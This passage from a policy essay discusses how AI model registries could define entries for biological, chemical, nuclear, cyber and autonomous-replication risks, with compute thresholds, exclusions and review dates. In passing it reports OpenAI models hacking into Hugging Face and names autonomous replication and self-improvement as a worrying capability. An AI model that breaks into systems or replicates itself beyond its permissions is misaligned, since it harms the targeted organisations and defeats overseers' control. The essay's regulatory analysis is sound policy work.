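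AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of molecules and how they fit together, which can be a step towards predicting whether an antibody will still recognise a changed virus. Draft C does not specify whether helping with one step counts as having the function, so two careful lawyers could agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether it has the function.

The word "measurements" makes it unclear whether Galactica and the frontier language model meet the data condition. Both were trained on scientific text, and virology papers report measurements. If training on a paper about an experiment counts as training on its results, the data condition excludes almost no large language model, and coverage depends on the function test. Developers of leading language models now routinely run biological tests before release, according to Epoch AI, so they could often tell whether their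 own models meet the function test. Outsiders would have to rely on what the companies publish.

A legislator could reduce the doubt by separating the two halves of draft C. Anyone who trained a model on the listed viral data would have to submit a short notification, and the heavier duties would depend on a test of what the model can do. The notification requirement would cover the small predictor, and also xTrimoPGLM-100B if its developers kept the viral proteins. It would not cover Evo 2 unless somebody retrained it on the viruses its developers had removed, and that person would then have to notify.

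### Entries for other fields

*AI Model Registries* contains a published proposal for entries well beyond biology. It would register a model at 10^23 operations if its training data related primarily to one of five areas, or if someone had demonstrated that the model lowered the barrier to entry in one of them:

- nuclear and radiological technology or weapons
- chemical weapons or the effects of chemicals on humans
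- biological sequences, biological weapons or biological design tools
- cyber security or cyberattacks
- autonomous replication, adaptation and self-improvement

The alternative based on demonstrated ability improves on the order's wording, because it could cover a language model with dangerous biological skills whatever its training data. The 10^23 threshold is less convincing, because *AI Model Registries* takes it from the executive order's biological entry and applies it to all five areas without separate reasoning for each. Its example figures are also meant to leave out every model deployed before 2024, but xTrimoPGLM-100B had already exceeded 10^23 in 2023.

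Wang and colleagues offer a stricter test for any rule based on a technology's specifications. They say the rule should be a last resort, for cases where regulating conduct and its effects is impractical. The harm should be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits should outweigh its costs. For a named entry, it makes sense to also ask whether the field has specialised models that a general threshold misses.

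Chemistry does have such models, including the drug-discovery system that designed nerve agents, but an entry at 10^23 would probably catch few of them because most are trained with far less compute. An entry with no compute threshold, for models trained on "the effect of chemicals on humans", would catch much of drug safety research, since companies predict toxicity to avoid it. A narrow entry for models that design nerve agents might be justified, but the case is weaker than for models that predict how pandemic viruses could change, because poisons are not contagious.

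In cyber security, recent alarm has been about general-purpose models. The Irish Times mentions Mythos and the OpenAI models that hacked into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. A general threshold and tests of hacking ability are aimed at such models, so an entry for specialised cyber models would add little at present. That could change if small models trained only for hacking became as effective as the large ones.

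The nuclear examples in *AI Model Registries* are mostly about where people use AI, such as power plants or the chain of command for nuclear weapons. A model of any size could be dangerous if it failed there, so a rule for the plant or the weapon fits better than an entry for a kind of model. Autonomous replication is a capability that a general-purpose model might acquire, and it's hard to say what would count as training data "relating to" it. A capability test could cover it without a named entry.

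Of the five areas, only biology and perhaps chemistry seem to have the combination that justifies a named entry today.

### Higher thresholds for harmless models

An AI counterpart to methanol's generous entry would let developers of a low-hazard kind of model use more compute before any duties applied.

Wang and colleagues warn that compute thresholds could cover benign applications like climate modelling, which is close to an argument for such an entry, but they do not propose a higher threshold for climate models. The EU's guidelines exclude weather models from the rules for general-purpose models. This is simpler than raising the threshold, but it sets no upper limit above which the rules would apply to an exceptionally large weather model.

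Under the executive order, a raised entry would have made little difference to biology, because even the largest known biological models were far below the general threshold. It would be more useful as an exception to a strict biological entry. A legislator who adopted draft B could set a threshold of 10^23 for models whose developers had removed all viruses that infect humans and other mammals from the training data. A university group working on enzymes could then use a hundred times more compute before it had to report. The ammonium nitrate entries work similarly.

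A model should lose its favourable threshold if someone retrains it on the viruses excluded from its training data, just as fertiliser can lose its favourable quantity if it becomes contaminated. The regulator would also need evidence that the developer had removed the data. Without it, developers would likely claim the threshold for models that don't qualify, as companies have tried to fit all kinds of products into the petroleum entry to get its generous quantity.

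### What an entry has to state

The description should let a developer work out from its own records whether the entry covers its model. An entry that uses a share of training data has to specify whether that means data collected or tokens processed. One that uses compute has to specify whether an earlier model's compute counts when someone builds on that model. One that refers to a function, as draft C does, has to specify whether help with a single step is enough.

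The entry should also state the reason for its threshold, which the executive order did not do. If the drafters had written that they set 10^23 just above the largest existing biological models, Commerce would have known to raise it once several models had passed it. If they had written that danger starts at 10^23, Commerce would have had reason to act when a model passed it.

Not every entry needs a compute threshold. In draft C, a threshold would only exclude the small tools the draft is meant to cover. An entry that does set a threshold has to state how to count operations.

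Exclusions matter most for draft C, because public health agencies and vaccine developers need models that predict how viruses change. Excluding these users from the entry entirely would be a mistake if they then published the weights. The entry could instead let them notify after an emergency has begun, and exempt work that stays inside an approved institution.

Someone must also be able to settle doubtful cases. Because testing biological tools directly can be dangerous, Halstead suggests that governments begin with published research. They would list the capabilities that worry them, regularly search papers for evidence that released models have those capabilities, and keep the results confidential. Such a search could reduce the doubts about xTrimoPGLM-100B and ESM3 at little risk, though it would miss abilities that nobody has looked for. Harder cases would need a laboratory that both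 developers and governments trust. The United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab might eventually do this work. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the lab has £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its independence would therefore be important if it had to rule on their models.

The entry needs a provisional rule for models whose testing is unfinished, as the Seveso Directive has for certain unclassified substances. The rule could require notification for a model whose status is in doubt but not impose the heavier duties, so that a university does not face expensive obligations while it waits for the result.

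Finally, the entry needs a review date. *AI Model Registries* suggests reviewing a register's standards every year or two, which suits a field where new tools appear quickly. The reviewers should have to publish a decision to keep, change or delete the entry, with a reason, even if they leave the number unchanged.
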